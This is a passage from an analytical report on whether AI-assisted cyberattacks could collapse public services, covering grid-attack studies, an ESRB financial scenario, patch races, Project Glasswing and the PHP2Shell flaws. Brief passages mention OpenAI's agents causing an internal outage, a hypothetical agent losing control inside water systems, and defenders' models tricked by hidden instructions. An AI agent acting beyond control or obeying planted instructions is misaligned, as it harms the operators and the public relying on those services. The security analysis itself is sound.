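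### Vastaamo

The closest precedent for how a mass exposure would affect people is the theft of patient records from Vastaamo, a private company that ran psychotherapy clinics in Finland. In 2018, a hacker stole the records of about 33,000 patients, including therapists' notes on matters such as abuse, affairs and suicidal thoughts. At the end of September 2020, he demanded 40 bitcoin, about €400,000, from the company. In October he started publishing patients' notes in batches of 100. When Vastaamo did not pay, he emailed the patients and demanded €200 from each, rising to €500 if they missed the first deadline. He also accidentally put the whole database online for a few hours, long enough for other people to copy it.

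In 2024, a Finnish district court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki of the crime, on charges including more than 20,000 counts of attempted extortion, and sentenced him to six years and three months in prison. Only about 20 patients are known to have paid. If each paid €200, he received roughly €4,000, or about 20 cents per patient he threatened.

At 2025 prices, just reading a victim's mailbox with AI would have cost more than that. Extorting everyone whose messages leaked might therefore lose money, unless better-tailored threats persuaded many more people to pay. Models are getting cheaper and may well make threats more persuasive, but nobody has published good evidence on how many more victims would pay. Criminals would probably concentrate on people with money or something serious to hide.

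The harm to the patients depended little on how much the extortionist earned. People who had told a therapist things they had never told their families had to live with the possibility that a neighbour or employer had read their notes. A bank can cancel a stolen card number, but nobody can recall the copies of a therapy note. Charities ran helplines, and the police took more than 20,000 reports. Finland could manage this for 33,000 people, but if most of the population were exposed, helpline workers and police officers would also be dealing with their own leaked messages.

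If everyone's secrets came out together, minor embarrassments would probably matter less, since an employer could hardly refuse to hire everyone who had ever sent a rude email. But a gay man could still be imprisoned in a country that punishes people for being gay, and a woman's violent former husband could look up her new address. A large leak would also let forgers mix invented messages in with real ones. Innocent people would then struggle to prove that a message was fake, and guilty people could dismiss real ones as forgeries.

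## How hacked computers turn into failed public services

Hackers can copy a hospital's records without stopping any of its machines. Interrupting hospital care, water, electricity or payments is harder than stealing data, because these services can often continue without some of their operators' computers.

### From the office to the pump

A water or power company usually has two kinds of network. The office network carries email, bills and staff records. The industrial network connects *programmable logic controllers*, small rugged computers that open valves, run pumps or switch circuits. If ransomware locks every computer in the office, the controllers can keep the pumps running, and staff can often operate the pumps by hand. Hospitals can fall back on paper and shops on cash, at least for a while.

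Office networks and control networks are rarely fully separate, because some employees need both. In December 2015, Russian hackers stole staff logins from the offices of Ukrainian power distributors, used them to reach the control systems, and switched off substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, until crews drove out and restored it by hand. It was the first documented attack on industrial systems to cause a large blackout, according to *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026).

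Some utilities also connect controllers directly to the internet, so attackers can reach them without first breaking into office computers. In late July 2026, an attack hit the industrial equipment of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota (McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026). Around the same time, attacks on water facilities in 12 US states caused flooding and water pressure problems, according to The Brussels Times' *Iranian hackers shut down British power plant* (2026). An attack that month also shut down a small British generator for four days. Britain's energy minister, Michael Shanks, called the generator "tiny" and said nobody had lost power (Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days*, 2026). Unnamed officials and press reports blamed Iran, but the British government had not done so publicly.

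A service can also fail while its machinery still works, if the office software that organises the work fails. NotPetya did not damage Maersk's ships, but it halted the company for a week, according to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse*. Port staff could not tell which containers to load. Southwest Airlines cancelled more than 15,000 flights in December 2022 after a blizzard overwhelmed its crew-scheduling system, though no attacker was involved.

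The failed software may belong to a supplier. In February 2024, hackers shut down Change Healthcare, the largest clearing house for medical bills in the United States. Doctors could still see patients, but many could not get paid, and some borrowed money to cover wages. More than two weeks later, the company's owner expected at least two more weeks of testing before payments flowed steadily, according to press reports quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*.

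Finally, operators may stop a service themselves. Ransomware infected Colonial Pipeline's office computers, and the company stopped pumping because it feared that the intruders might reach the pipeline's controls. In other cases, operators can't safely keep equipment running because they can no longer monitor it. *GRID-MRI* (2026), a simulation based on an attack on Poland's energy system in December 2025, includes a scenario in which attackers disrupt communications with six solar plants. The operators can no longer monitor or control the plants, which have to disconnect from the grid.

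A precautionary shutdown can make sense even when damage is unlikely. Suppose closing for a day costs an operator $5 million, while damaged equipment would cost $200 million. Closing is worthwhile if the operator thinks there is more than a 2.5% chance that an intruder could damage the equipment that day. After attacks on a widely used industrial product, thousands of operators might face this choice in the same week. If most of them closed, the public would lose far more services than the attackers had attacked directly.

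### GovAI's study of the US power grid

Losing electricity would do more to stop other public services than losing any other service. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that attackers would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of economic damage through the US grid. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

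The 2015 Ukrainian blackout gives a rough check on that figure. A hundred million people without power for a week adds up to 16.8 billion person-hours. The Ukrainian attack caused 1.35 million, if we count each of the 225,000 customers as one person and assume they all lost power for the full six hours. The imagined attack is about 12,000 times larger.

GovAI considered two ways to cause such a blackout. One is to physically damage critical equipment, so that the power stays off until someone repairs or replaces it. This could take a long time, because manufacturers build many large transformers to order and delivery can take more than a year. But a grid has other routes for power, and it has devices that disconnect equipment before it burns out, so breaking one transformer would not be enough.

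The other way is to start a cascading blackout and then sustain it. In a cascade, a failed line or power station shifts its load onto its neighbours, some of which disconnect to protect themselves and pass a still larger load on to the rest. An accidental cascade in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, but most of the equipment was undamaged, and most customers had power again within two days. Attackers who wanted a week-long blackout would have to disrupt the restart repeatedly while every operator in the region was looking for them.

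GovAI found no single technical step that either plan depends on. The main constraint is *operational capacity*, the ability to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. At each utility, the attackers must break in, understand how the equipment behaves, keep their access hidden, and coordinate their timing with the other attacks. AISI's Zero Energy test had only one target and no physical equipment.

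Intrusions become much harder to hide as the number of targets grows. Suppose attackers have secret access to 60 utilities, and each utility has a 2% chance per month of noticing. The chance that one intrusion stays hidden for six months is 0.98⁶, or about 89%. The chance that all 60 stay hidden that long is 0.98³⁶⁰, or about 1 in 1,400. If the first utility to notice warned the others, the plan would almost certainly fail.

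In practice, the warning might not reach them in time. In an older analysis, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) judged that US utilities were only starting to share such information with each other. AI could also shorten the preparation. If agents got into all 60 utilities and were ready within two weeks, their chance of staying hidden would rise to 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. This would relax part of GovAI's constraint, but an attacker would still need the knowledge required at each site.

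GovAI concluded that the $100 billion scenario is a poor threshold for triggering costly precautions designed specifically against it. An AI system that let low-skilled attackers carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other areas first. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack without AI, but fear of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them outside active conflicts. GovAI thought attacks causing $10 billion of damage looked easier to carry out and might make better thresholds.

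GovAI's estimate implies that a power outage causes about $143 of damage per person per day. At that rate, attackers could reach the smaller figure of $10 billion by cutting power to 50 million people for about a day and a half, which is close to what happened by accident in 2003. They would need to start a cascade of failures, but they might not need to sustain it.

The difficulty of the larger attack also depends on how much a day without power costs. In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge imagined hackers disabling 50 of the almost 700 generators in the north-eastern United States. Fortune (2015) reported that the blackout would last about four days and cost $243 billion, and CFR put the number of people affected at 93 million. That is about $650 per person per day, more than four times GovAI's rate. If Lloyd's was right, a blackout of less than two days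 could cost $100 billion. Some of the gap may come from indirect losses, which Lloyd's included, but it is too wide to treat GovAI's week as a firm minimum.

### Why finance might need fewer targets

An attack on finance might not need hundreds of targets, because banks pay each other and settle trades through a much smaller number of shared systems that are hard to replace at short notice. The European Systemic Risk Board is an EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) concluded that the newest models had caused a "structural increase" in the risk to these systems and that no existing framework could fully deal with it.

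A single flaw could expose many banks at once because they share so much technology. They often run similar software with the same open-source components, and they depend on a few companies for cloud computing, security and AI. Larger EU banks have to register their technology suppliers, but the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warned that the register may miss the suppliers' own suppliers. Even a bank that found such a dependency could not fix a flaw in the supplier's technology by itself.

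The banks would also have less time to respond. Researchers who find a serious flaw often give its developer up to 90 days to prepare a patch before they publish, and attackers used to need more time to build a working exploit. The ESRB reports that current models can compress the whole process into less than a day, partly by using the patch to find the flaw. If a bank needs three days to test a patch and attackers need one to build the exploit, the bank is exposed for two days even if it does everything right. Skipping the tests would risk a failure like CrowdStrike's.

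The ESRB's Appendix B contains three hypothetical scenarios. In one, criminals rob smaller institutions, and worried customers move their deposits to larger banks. In another, foreign spies sit unnoticed inside big banks and regulators. Only the third stops essential services:

1. A hostile state obtains a fully working copy of a frontier AI model. Intelligence agencies expect the model to leak more widely within months, but they wrongly conclude that the state will use it mainly against defence, energy and water.
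2. The state uses the model to get into the systems that handle Europe's payments and settle its trades. It also prepares a disinformation campaign to frighten the public.
3. The operators catch some of the intrusions but miss the more sophisticated ones. EU institutions have no comparable model and no common system for sharing signs of such attacks.
4. The state realises that it can't hide its use of the model much longer. It brings the attack forward and relies on whatever access it has gained so far.
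5. The attack begins together with the disinformation campaign. Too many systems fail at once for the operators' backup plans to cope.
6. The state leaks the model to criminals and activists, who join in with attacks of their own. Key financial services suffer severe disruption, with lasting damage to the EU's financial sector.

The ESRB does not estimate how likely any of this is or how long payments would be down. Step 5 is the hardest to believe, because in it an attack that began early, with incomplete access, still overwhelms every backup plan. GovAI's analysis suggests that a rushed attack on the US grid would fall well short of causing a week-long blackout. Such an attack might do better against payments if hitting a few central systems were enough, but their operators have more money for security than a small water utility does.

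The scenario also assumes that Europe has no comparable model. The ESRB stopped collecting evidence on 1 June 2026, months before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. European banks can now use that open model to test their own defences, but criminals can use it too and no longer have to wait for a state to leak a model.

A loss of public confidence could turn even a short technical failure into a financial one. A healthy bank lends out most of its deposits, so if 10% is ready for withdrawal and customers want 15%, it has to borrow or sell assets quickly. A central bank can normally lend it the money, but the loan depends on payment systems that would be under attack in this case.

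### The restraint of states

The hostile state in the ESRB's story decides to attack, but few real states have made that decision. The technology entrepreneur Steve Newman, writing for the Center for AI Safety while Change Healthcare was still offline, thought this explained why infrastructure so rarely fails. He called the situation a "cyberattack overhang", meaning that many systems are open to attack and stay safe mostly because those who could attack them are reluctant to.

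His main evidence was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that US agencies found inside the networks of American infrastructure. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing for later disruption, but the hackers had not caused any. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, said in Axios' *The Big One* that one reason for such caution is that states know the United States would respond to an attack, possibly outside cyberspace as well.

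If Newman is right, cheap AI is dangerous because it adds attackers who have less to lose. Suppose five states could black out a large region, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying in any year. There would be an attempt about once every 200 years on average. If 1,000 groups had the same ability, there would be about one a year, even if each group were as reluctant as the states.

Criminals can show less restraint. In 2022, a ransomware campaign against Costa Rica's government led the country to declare a national emergency, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). AI is also enabling more people to carry out attacks. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services for a widespread campaign in February 2026. But that attacker used stolen credentials to get into poorly protected devices,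 which falls far short of the operational capacity GovAI describes.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI is Assisting Cyberattacks* went further, arguing that AI able to attack critical infrastructure from start to finish could be a weapon comparable with nuclear arms and easier to acquire. It is plausible that such AI would be easier to acquire, given how quickly open models have followed the leading companies' models. But to be comparable with nuclear arms, it would have to be able to cause damage on a vast scale, and GovAI's study gives good reason to doubt that a model would gain this ability just by learning to attack a single power station.

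A lack of attacks is also ambiguous evidence, because states that can't do much damage look the same from outside as states that choose not to. Wars help to tell them apart. Russia has had strong reasons to black out Ukraine since 2022, yet it has relied mainly on missiles and drones. If Iran was behind the attacks of July 2026, it was willing to hit power and water during a war, but the known damage was small. Both cases suggest that limited ability, as well as restraint, has kept the damage down. They are weaker evidence about China, which has not fought such a war, and about what Russia or Iran could do with better AI models.

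Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, told Axios that a major attack would hit a few targets or one industry, because it makes no sense to use up the best weapons on everything. Such an attack would usually not cause a society-wide collapse. But his reasoning depends on good exploits being scarce. An attacker who can replace an exploit for a few thousand dollars has less reason to save it.

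Restraint also does little to prevent accidents. Nakasone suggested that a state that has already hacked into food or water systems might lose control of an AI agent there and cause an outage it did not intend. In July, OpenAI's agents caused an outage inside the company, which makes this easier to imagine.

### Varied and disconnected machines

Disasters may also be rare because industrial systems are hard to attack in bulk. Two power stations may use different equipment from different decades, and some stations aren't connected to the internet. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010, probably reached its offline target on a USB stick. Its makers tailored the damage to that plant's equipment, so the worm spread to many other computers without harming the machinery connected to them.

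The US grid has more than 7,300 power plants, according to *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS treats the grid's size and its patchwork of regulators as weaknesses. Researchers at Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a US research laboratory, see an advantage in spreading generation out further, because if solar panels and batteries were widespread, an enemy would have to disrupt far more targets to cause a blackout.

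They are right if each target needs its own attack. But the same researchers note that companies called *aggregators* increasingly control the output of many small installations. An intruder who took over an aggregator could switch off thousands of solar panels through one set of controls. In *GRID-MRI*'s worst case, attackers disconnect nine solar plants in a coordinated sequence and remove 1,540 megawatts, about eight times the loss in its mildest scenario, which involves a single 190-megawatt plant. The researchers assumed an attacker with unlimited resources, but shared controls would reduce the resources needed.

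Different operators also buy the same equipment. In August 2026, the NSA (2026) and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to prepare attacks on one family of Siemens controllers. These controllers run machinery in industries including manufacturing, energy, water treatment and chemicals. The agencies described scouting and tool development, and did not report a wave of shutdowns. Still, the warning is evidence that AI is helping attackers with industrial equipment as well as office software. Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial system, also suggests that attackers may soon find it easier to adapt to equipment they haven't seen before.

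Disconnection is a stronger defence than variety, and operators can choose it. After the Minnesota attacks, CISA urged water utilities to take their exposed systems down (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*). A small utility that does so loses remote control, but it can send someone to check the pumps and turn the valves. Card payments have no manual equivalent because they are messages between computers, so a bank that disconnects to protect itself also stops its customers from paying by card.

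## Whether defenders can repair systems faster than attackers break them

A bank that has to stay connected must repair its systems while they are running. AI models have made the first step, finding the flaws, much faster, but they have helped less with the later steps.

### The life of a patch

Most patches go through six stages:

1. Discovery. A researcher or an AI model finds a flaw.
2. Private report. The finder checks that the flaw is real and tells only the developer.
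3. Fix. The developer writes a patch and makes sure that it doesn't break anything else.
4. Release. The developer publishes the patch, usually with a notice of how serious the flaw is.
5. Testing. Each organisation tries the patch on a few machines to make sure its own programs still work.
6. Installation. The organisation installs the patch everywhere else, often at night because the machines have to restart.

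Researchers customarily give developers 90 days to patch a flaw before publishing its details. If the patch comes out sooner, they wait about 45 days after its release to publish. Anthropic follows this custom for the flaws its models find. The secrecy works only until an attacker finds the same flaw independently, and AI makes such a discovery more likely.

Much of the secrecy also ends when the patch comes out, even if nobody publishes any details, because attackers can compare the program before and after the update. If a patch changes ten lines in a program of millions, the flaw is probably in or near those ten. An exploit based on the comparison will work on machines that haven't installed the patch. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a Google report that hackers now use language models for this. Releasing a patch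 without describing the flaw doesn't prevent such comparisons, and it gives users less reason to install the patch quickly.

### The exposure window

An organisation's *exposure window* is the time from when attackers have a working exploit to when the organisation installs the patch. If it installs the patch first, the window is zero.

The timeline below is invented, but two of its figures are close to published ones. Anthropic found that serious flaws discovered by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and the ESRB's figure for how long attackers take to build an exploit is close to the one day used here.

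| Event | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher reports the flaw | day 0 | day 0 |
| The developer releases a patch | day 60 | day 14 |
| Attackers build an exploit from the patch | day 90 | day 15 |
| A firm finishes installing the patch | day 105 | day 34 |
| **The firm's exposure window** | **15 days** | **19 days** |

The defenders get much faster in this example. The developer saves 46 days, and the firm tests and installs the patch in 20 days instead of 45. But the attackers need one day instead of 30, so the window grows from 15 days to 19. The firm would have to finish within 16 days of the release to get the window back to 15 days, and within one day to close it.

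AI helps defenders more if attackers find the flaw without waiting for the patch. If attackers had an exploit on day 5, the firm would be exposed for 100 days before AI and 29 days with it. Faster fixes therefore help most against zero-days, while organisations that are slow to install patches are harmed most by faster exploits.

Most organisations are slow to patch flaws. Healey reports that the gap between the announcement of a flaw and the first confirmed attack has fallen from 10 months to 3 hours in five years, while organisations take 243 days on average to patch. Verizon's annual study of data breaches gives a shorter repair time. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, the study found that the average time to fix a flaw completely had risen from 32 days to 43, and that the typical organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier.

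The two averages are so far apart that they probably measure different things. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of critical flaws, so an average that counted only finished repairs would make repairs look faster than they are. The 3-hour figure covers only flaws that attackers went on to use, and they ignore most flaws. Still, an average repair time of 32 days is far too slow for the flaws they do use.

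### Project Glasswing's backlog

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, began with about 50 vetted partners, who found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software within about a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

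Repairs went more slowly, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. By 22 May, human experts had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as real flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, including some that it passed on unchecked because the maintainers preferred that. Only 75 of these, or 14%, had a patch.

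Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most of the 90-day periods had only just begun, some developers fix flaws without announcing it, and the maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the figures "fishy" and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic's reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't check how much each one matters without those details.

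Unfixed flaws pile up quickly when reports arrive faster than repairs. If a project receives five reports of serious flaws a month and can fix only two, it will have 36 open flaws after a year, and an attacker with a similar model could also find each of them. The Center for Internet Security blames such backlogs for the closure of some *bug bounties*, schemes that pay outsiders to report flaws, including the one run by cURL, a free program for transferring data.

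Companies repair their own code faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer to look at each flaw. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

A patch from an open-source project may also have to go through several steps before it protects the devices that need it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices, and built an exploit that could help an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed the library, but a device with an affected copy stays vulnerable until its manufacturer includes the fix in an update and the owner installs it.

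### 423 fixes in Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has had the clearest success. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mythos Preview found 271 of them for a single release of the browser. Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity, which means normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. Some of the bugs Mozilla has described were 15 or 20 years old.

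Mozilla had tried older models, such as GPT-4, but they raised too many false alarms. Its new system makes the model write and run a test to trigger each bug it reports. If the test doesn't trigger the bug, the system drops the report. This removes much of the work that open-source maintainers complain about most, which is sorting real flaws from imaginary ones.

People still had to do much of the remaining work. More than 100 people contributed code to the repairs, and Mozilla describes long working days over several months. Firefox is also unusually favorable to defenders, because Mozilla controls the code, employs the engineers and can send updates automatically to most users. A volunteer project may have none of these advantages.

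An attacker would usually need to combine several of the 423 bugs to take over a computer, because the browser runs each web page in a *sandbox*, a barrier that keeps the page away from the rest of the machine. Mozilla's logs show that Mythos Preview repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox by one route and failed because Mozilla had earlier redesigned that part of the browser instead of fixing its bugs one at a time. This supports the readers of Overcoming Bias who told Hanson that layered security would hold up better than he expected.

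### A thousand patches a month

Microsoft has increased its patching even more. It fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in October 2026 and 1,093 in November, according to *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026). A year earlier, it averaged about 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI for much of the increase.

These numbers exaggerate the extra work for customers, who install the fixes in bundles. Attackers may also have little interest in most of the flaws. Microsoft knew of attacks on only one of November's 1,093 flaws, which was in its email program Outlook. Satnam Narang, a researcher at the security firm Tenable, told CyberScoop that AI was creating "larger haystacks" without finding more needles. He advised organisations to concentrate on the flaws in their own systems that attackers can reach.

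That is sensible advice for a team that can't patch everything at once, but it is less reassuring as a forecast, because a count made on release day leaves out the exploits that attackers will build from the patches. Attackers would ignore nearly all of the 1,093 if each exploit needed a skilled person, but they will exploit more of them if a model can try them all with little effort.

### Three views of who gains

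The most direct argument that attackers gain comes from four staff members of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) argues that equal tools can still favour attackers, because a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in.

Suppose a company has 1,000 possible ways in and secures each with 99% reliability. If failures are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are secure is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so an attacker who can try them all will almost certainly get in. The chance that all are secure rises to 37% at 99.9% reliability and 90% at 99.99%. The attacker's advantage therefore shrinks quickly as defenders become more reliable. Further barriers inside the company can also keep an attacker who gets in from taking over all of it.

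Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a complete attack costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. The lower figure is only the price of the same amount of text from a cheaper model, which may well fail to complete the attack. They also found that newly published critical flaws rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. They warn that such counts depend on the amount of software and the number of researchers, as well as on AI.

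The BIS staff members' argument about incentives may matter more in the long run. A bank that pays to find a flaw in shared software protects every other user of that software but bears the whole cost of the search. Each bank therefore has a reason to search too little and rely on others. The staff members want authorities to coordinate the searches and share the results, and they want defenders to get the newest models before attackers do.

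Healey expects the near future to resemble the period from 1999 to 2004, when major worms caused more than $250 billion of damage in 2025 dollars. Security improved after customers and policymakers pressured Microsoft, which stopped work on new Windows features for two months while 8,500 employees focused on security.

This precedent is encouraging, but the improvement took time. Microsoft's pause came in early 2002, and Slammer, Blaster and Sasser all followed within about two years, mostly attacking software that Microsoft had released before the pause. One company could also fix much of the problem then, whereas the vulnerable software of 2026 comes from thousands of companies and volunteers. Still, the world got through $250 billion of worm damage without a collapse, although it depended less on computers then.

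Healey thinks AI might eventually form a protective "umbrella" over most networks. At first it would cover the best-funded security teams and the customers of a few large AI and technology companies. Everyone else would depend on those companies and on the governments that regulate them. In June 2026, the US government briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a foreign bank could lose this protection because of a US government decision.

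Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, also expects a dangerous transition, but he is more confident about what follows. He thinks AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers, though for now it seems easier to find and exploit a flaw than to find and fix one. Once Mozilla fixes a bug in Firefox, attackers cannot use it against updated browsers. If developers routinely have AI models search new code for flaws before release, most will never reach users.

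Schneier's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* says that whether defenders can outpace attackers depends heavily on things nobody knows yet, including how well AI will learn to write secure code and how quickly it can produce patches that customers trust. AI might speed up testing by trying each patch on a copy of the customer's network. Attackers might trick the defenders' models with instructions hidden in the material those models read, and it is unclear whether anyone can prevent this completely.

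In September, when Microsoft was about to fix a record 972 flaws, Schneier (2026) predicted in *Microsoft's Patching* that the number of flaws fixed each month would keep rising as models improved, then fall as the flaws ran out. The number rose in October and fell in November, but one lower month doesn't show that the peak has passed.

All three views allow for a bad period followed by a better one. They disagree mostly about how long the bad period lasts and who gets through it safely. Manheim's point matters most for a sudden collapse: even if AI favours defence in the end, that won't help in the short term. A shortage of old flaws wouldn't completely end the race either, because developers would still make some mistakes and each new patch would still give attackers a starting point within hours. Automatic installation would shorten that race for ordinary computers, but many machines never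 receive a patch.

### Machines that nobody updates

In *Y2K 2.0* (2026), the writer and technologist Anil Dash compares the problem to the Y2K bug. Many old programs stored years as two digits, and engineers had to repair them before 1 January 2000. They succeeded so well that many people later thought the danger had been imaginary. Dash thinks the new problem is harder because nobody knows which systems have the fault or when the deadline is. He expects millions of apps and devices to go without updates.

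A camera or router may go unpatched because its maker has closed or has no security staff, or because the device can't receive updates. A hospital may keep a scanner with old software because the machine still works well and is too expensive to replace. Industrial controllers can run for decades, and their owners dislike stopping them for updates. Healey also lists satellites and weapons systems among the equipment that AI defenses may not protect.

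Faster patching doesn't help devices that no longer receive updates. AI can put them at greater risk, because attackers can use it to examine a patch for a newer product and may find a flaw that the old one shares. Owners can disconnect these devices, put them behind a firewall or replace them. Schneier suggests that using AI to monitor network traffic could also protect them. That would help a hospital with a security team, but a household with an old router would probably need its internet provider to do the monitoring.

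### The cost of hurry

Installing patches faster has a cost, because some patches break things. A run of outages in November 2026 led many people to suspect hackers or AI. Grantham-Philips and colleagues collected the explanations that the organisations gave:

| Date | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed worldwide | a server upgrade, and a hidden defect in a network fix that began in the summer |
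| 13 November | US flights stayed on the ground for more than four hours | a malfunction in the aviation regulator's network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase payments ran late | a software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service had problems | an internal update |
| 17 November | A classified NSA network went offline | routine maintenance |

The US government saw no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft said its outage did not come from AI or AI agents. Only the NSA outage is directly connected to the race to patch systems. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including some at the NSA, had failed to restart after the patching that followed October's PHP alert. The NSA attributed its outage to routine maintenance, which is compatible with Clayton's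 account if that maintenance consisted of installing patches.

Two of the other cases involved updates or upgrades, but nobody has said that these were meant to fix flaws found by AI. The cluster is therefore weak evidence that hurried patching is already causing widespread disruption. Going by the stated causes, the cases also weren't linked, since the organisations had separate faults in the same week. CrowdStrike's 2024 failure is much better evidence of what a faulty update can do.

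Installing a patch without testing it can be the right choice when attackers develop exploits quickly. Suppose a firm that skips testing faces a 0.5% chance of an outage costing $10 million, for an expected loss of $50,000. If a week of testing carries a 0.1% chance of a break-in costing $20 million, the expected loss from waiting is $20,000, so the firm should test. If faster exploits raise that chance to 1%, the expected loss from waiting rises to $200,000, and the firm should install the patch at once.

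That calculation works for one firm, but if every firm follows it, one faulty update could cause another failure like CrowdStrike's. Developers can reduce this risk by sending an update to a small share of customers first and stopping if their machines crash.

According to Breaking Defense (2026), officials at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, considered stopping all patching at the start of the war in Ukraine because they were unsure which systems they could safely interrupt. They decided this was untenable and instead set up a team to review every planned interruption.

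Governments have struggled to decide how long to allow for repairs. On 10 November, CISA gave federal agencies until the end of the month to fix the Outlook flaw, although attackers were already using it (Greig, *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*, 2026). In the spring, experts had debated whether to give agencies days instead of weeks. Many doubted that shorter deadlines alone would speed up repairs and thought they might slow some down (ThreatBeat, *Cyber Briefing*, 2026). Agencies also need enough staff and a safe way to restart old systems.

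### The "limited window"

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations published an open letter warning of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, as CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reported. During this window, defenders can use AI to repair old weaknesses before AI-enabled attacks become far more common and sophisticated. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic, issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) put the window's length at months.

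OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks every organisation to treat its worst weaknesses as urgently as an attack in progress. If a patch would interrupt an essential service, the organisation should use another protection and check that it works. The letter asks security companies to help operators of critical infrastructure install and check fixes, and governments to pay for defence where hospitals and water utilities lack the money. It asks AI companies to provide "significant funding", training and access to their models.

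Some of the companies that signed will profit if customers buy more AI for defence, and the letter commits nobody to a particular sum or date. Its priorities are still reasonable, because most of them deal with the slow stages of patching, where a small utility needs money and technicians more than another list of flaws.

By the end of the year, defenders were already running out of time to repair systems before attackers had models like Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Moonshot AI released the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro about five months later. At Verizon's average of 43 days per repair, an organisation that learned of a critical flaw on the day of the August letter would have finished fixing it in early October.

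## The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP released emergency patches for two flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, that let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. No other event has come as close to testing the collapse scenario. PHP runs about 70% of the world's websites, so one exploit could in principle have worked on much of the web before most owners had patched anything. By 22 October, attackers had made millions of attempts to use the flaws. By the end of the month, investigators knew of about 25 real machines that attackers had taken over.

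### The two flaws

PHP is a programming language for building web pages. When a visitor asks for a page, a PHP program on the server fetches the content, assembles the page and sends it. WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three popular programs for running websites, all use PHP.

The 70% figure in the headline of CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* measures how widespread PHP is. It is a poor estimate of how many sites an attacker could have taken over, because one hosting company may run thousands of small sites and can patch them all in an afternoon. The figure also leaves out non-website equipment. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria noted that old home routers, storage boxes and office appliances run PHP too, though he considered them low-risk unless outsiders could reach them.

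PHP gives each request a limited amount of memory. If a request uses it up, PHP stops partway through, and the vulnerable versions did not always clean up properly afterwards. An attacker who sent the right requests could use what was left behind to run their own code. According to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), the flaws affected every version from 5.4.0, released in 2012, to 8.5.11. PHP's developers rated the severity at 9.2 out of 10, and the security firm watchTowr rated it 10.

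The attacker's code would have only the permissions of the PHP process. That could be enough to steal a site's data, change its pages or install a back door, according to a notice from the security firm Malwarebytes quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). Taking full control of the machine would normally require a second exploit.

### How researchers found them

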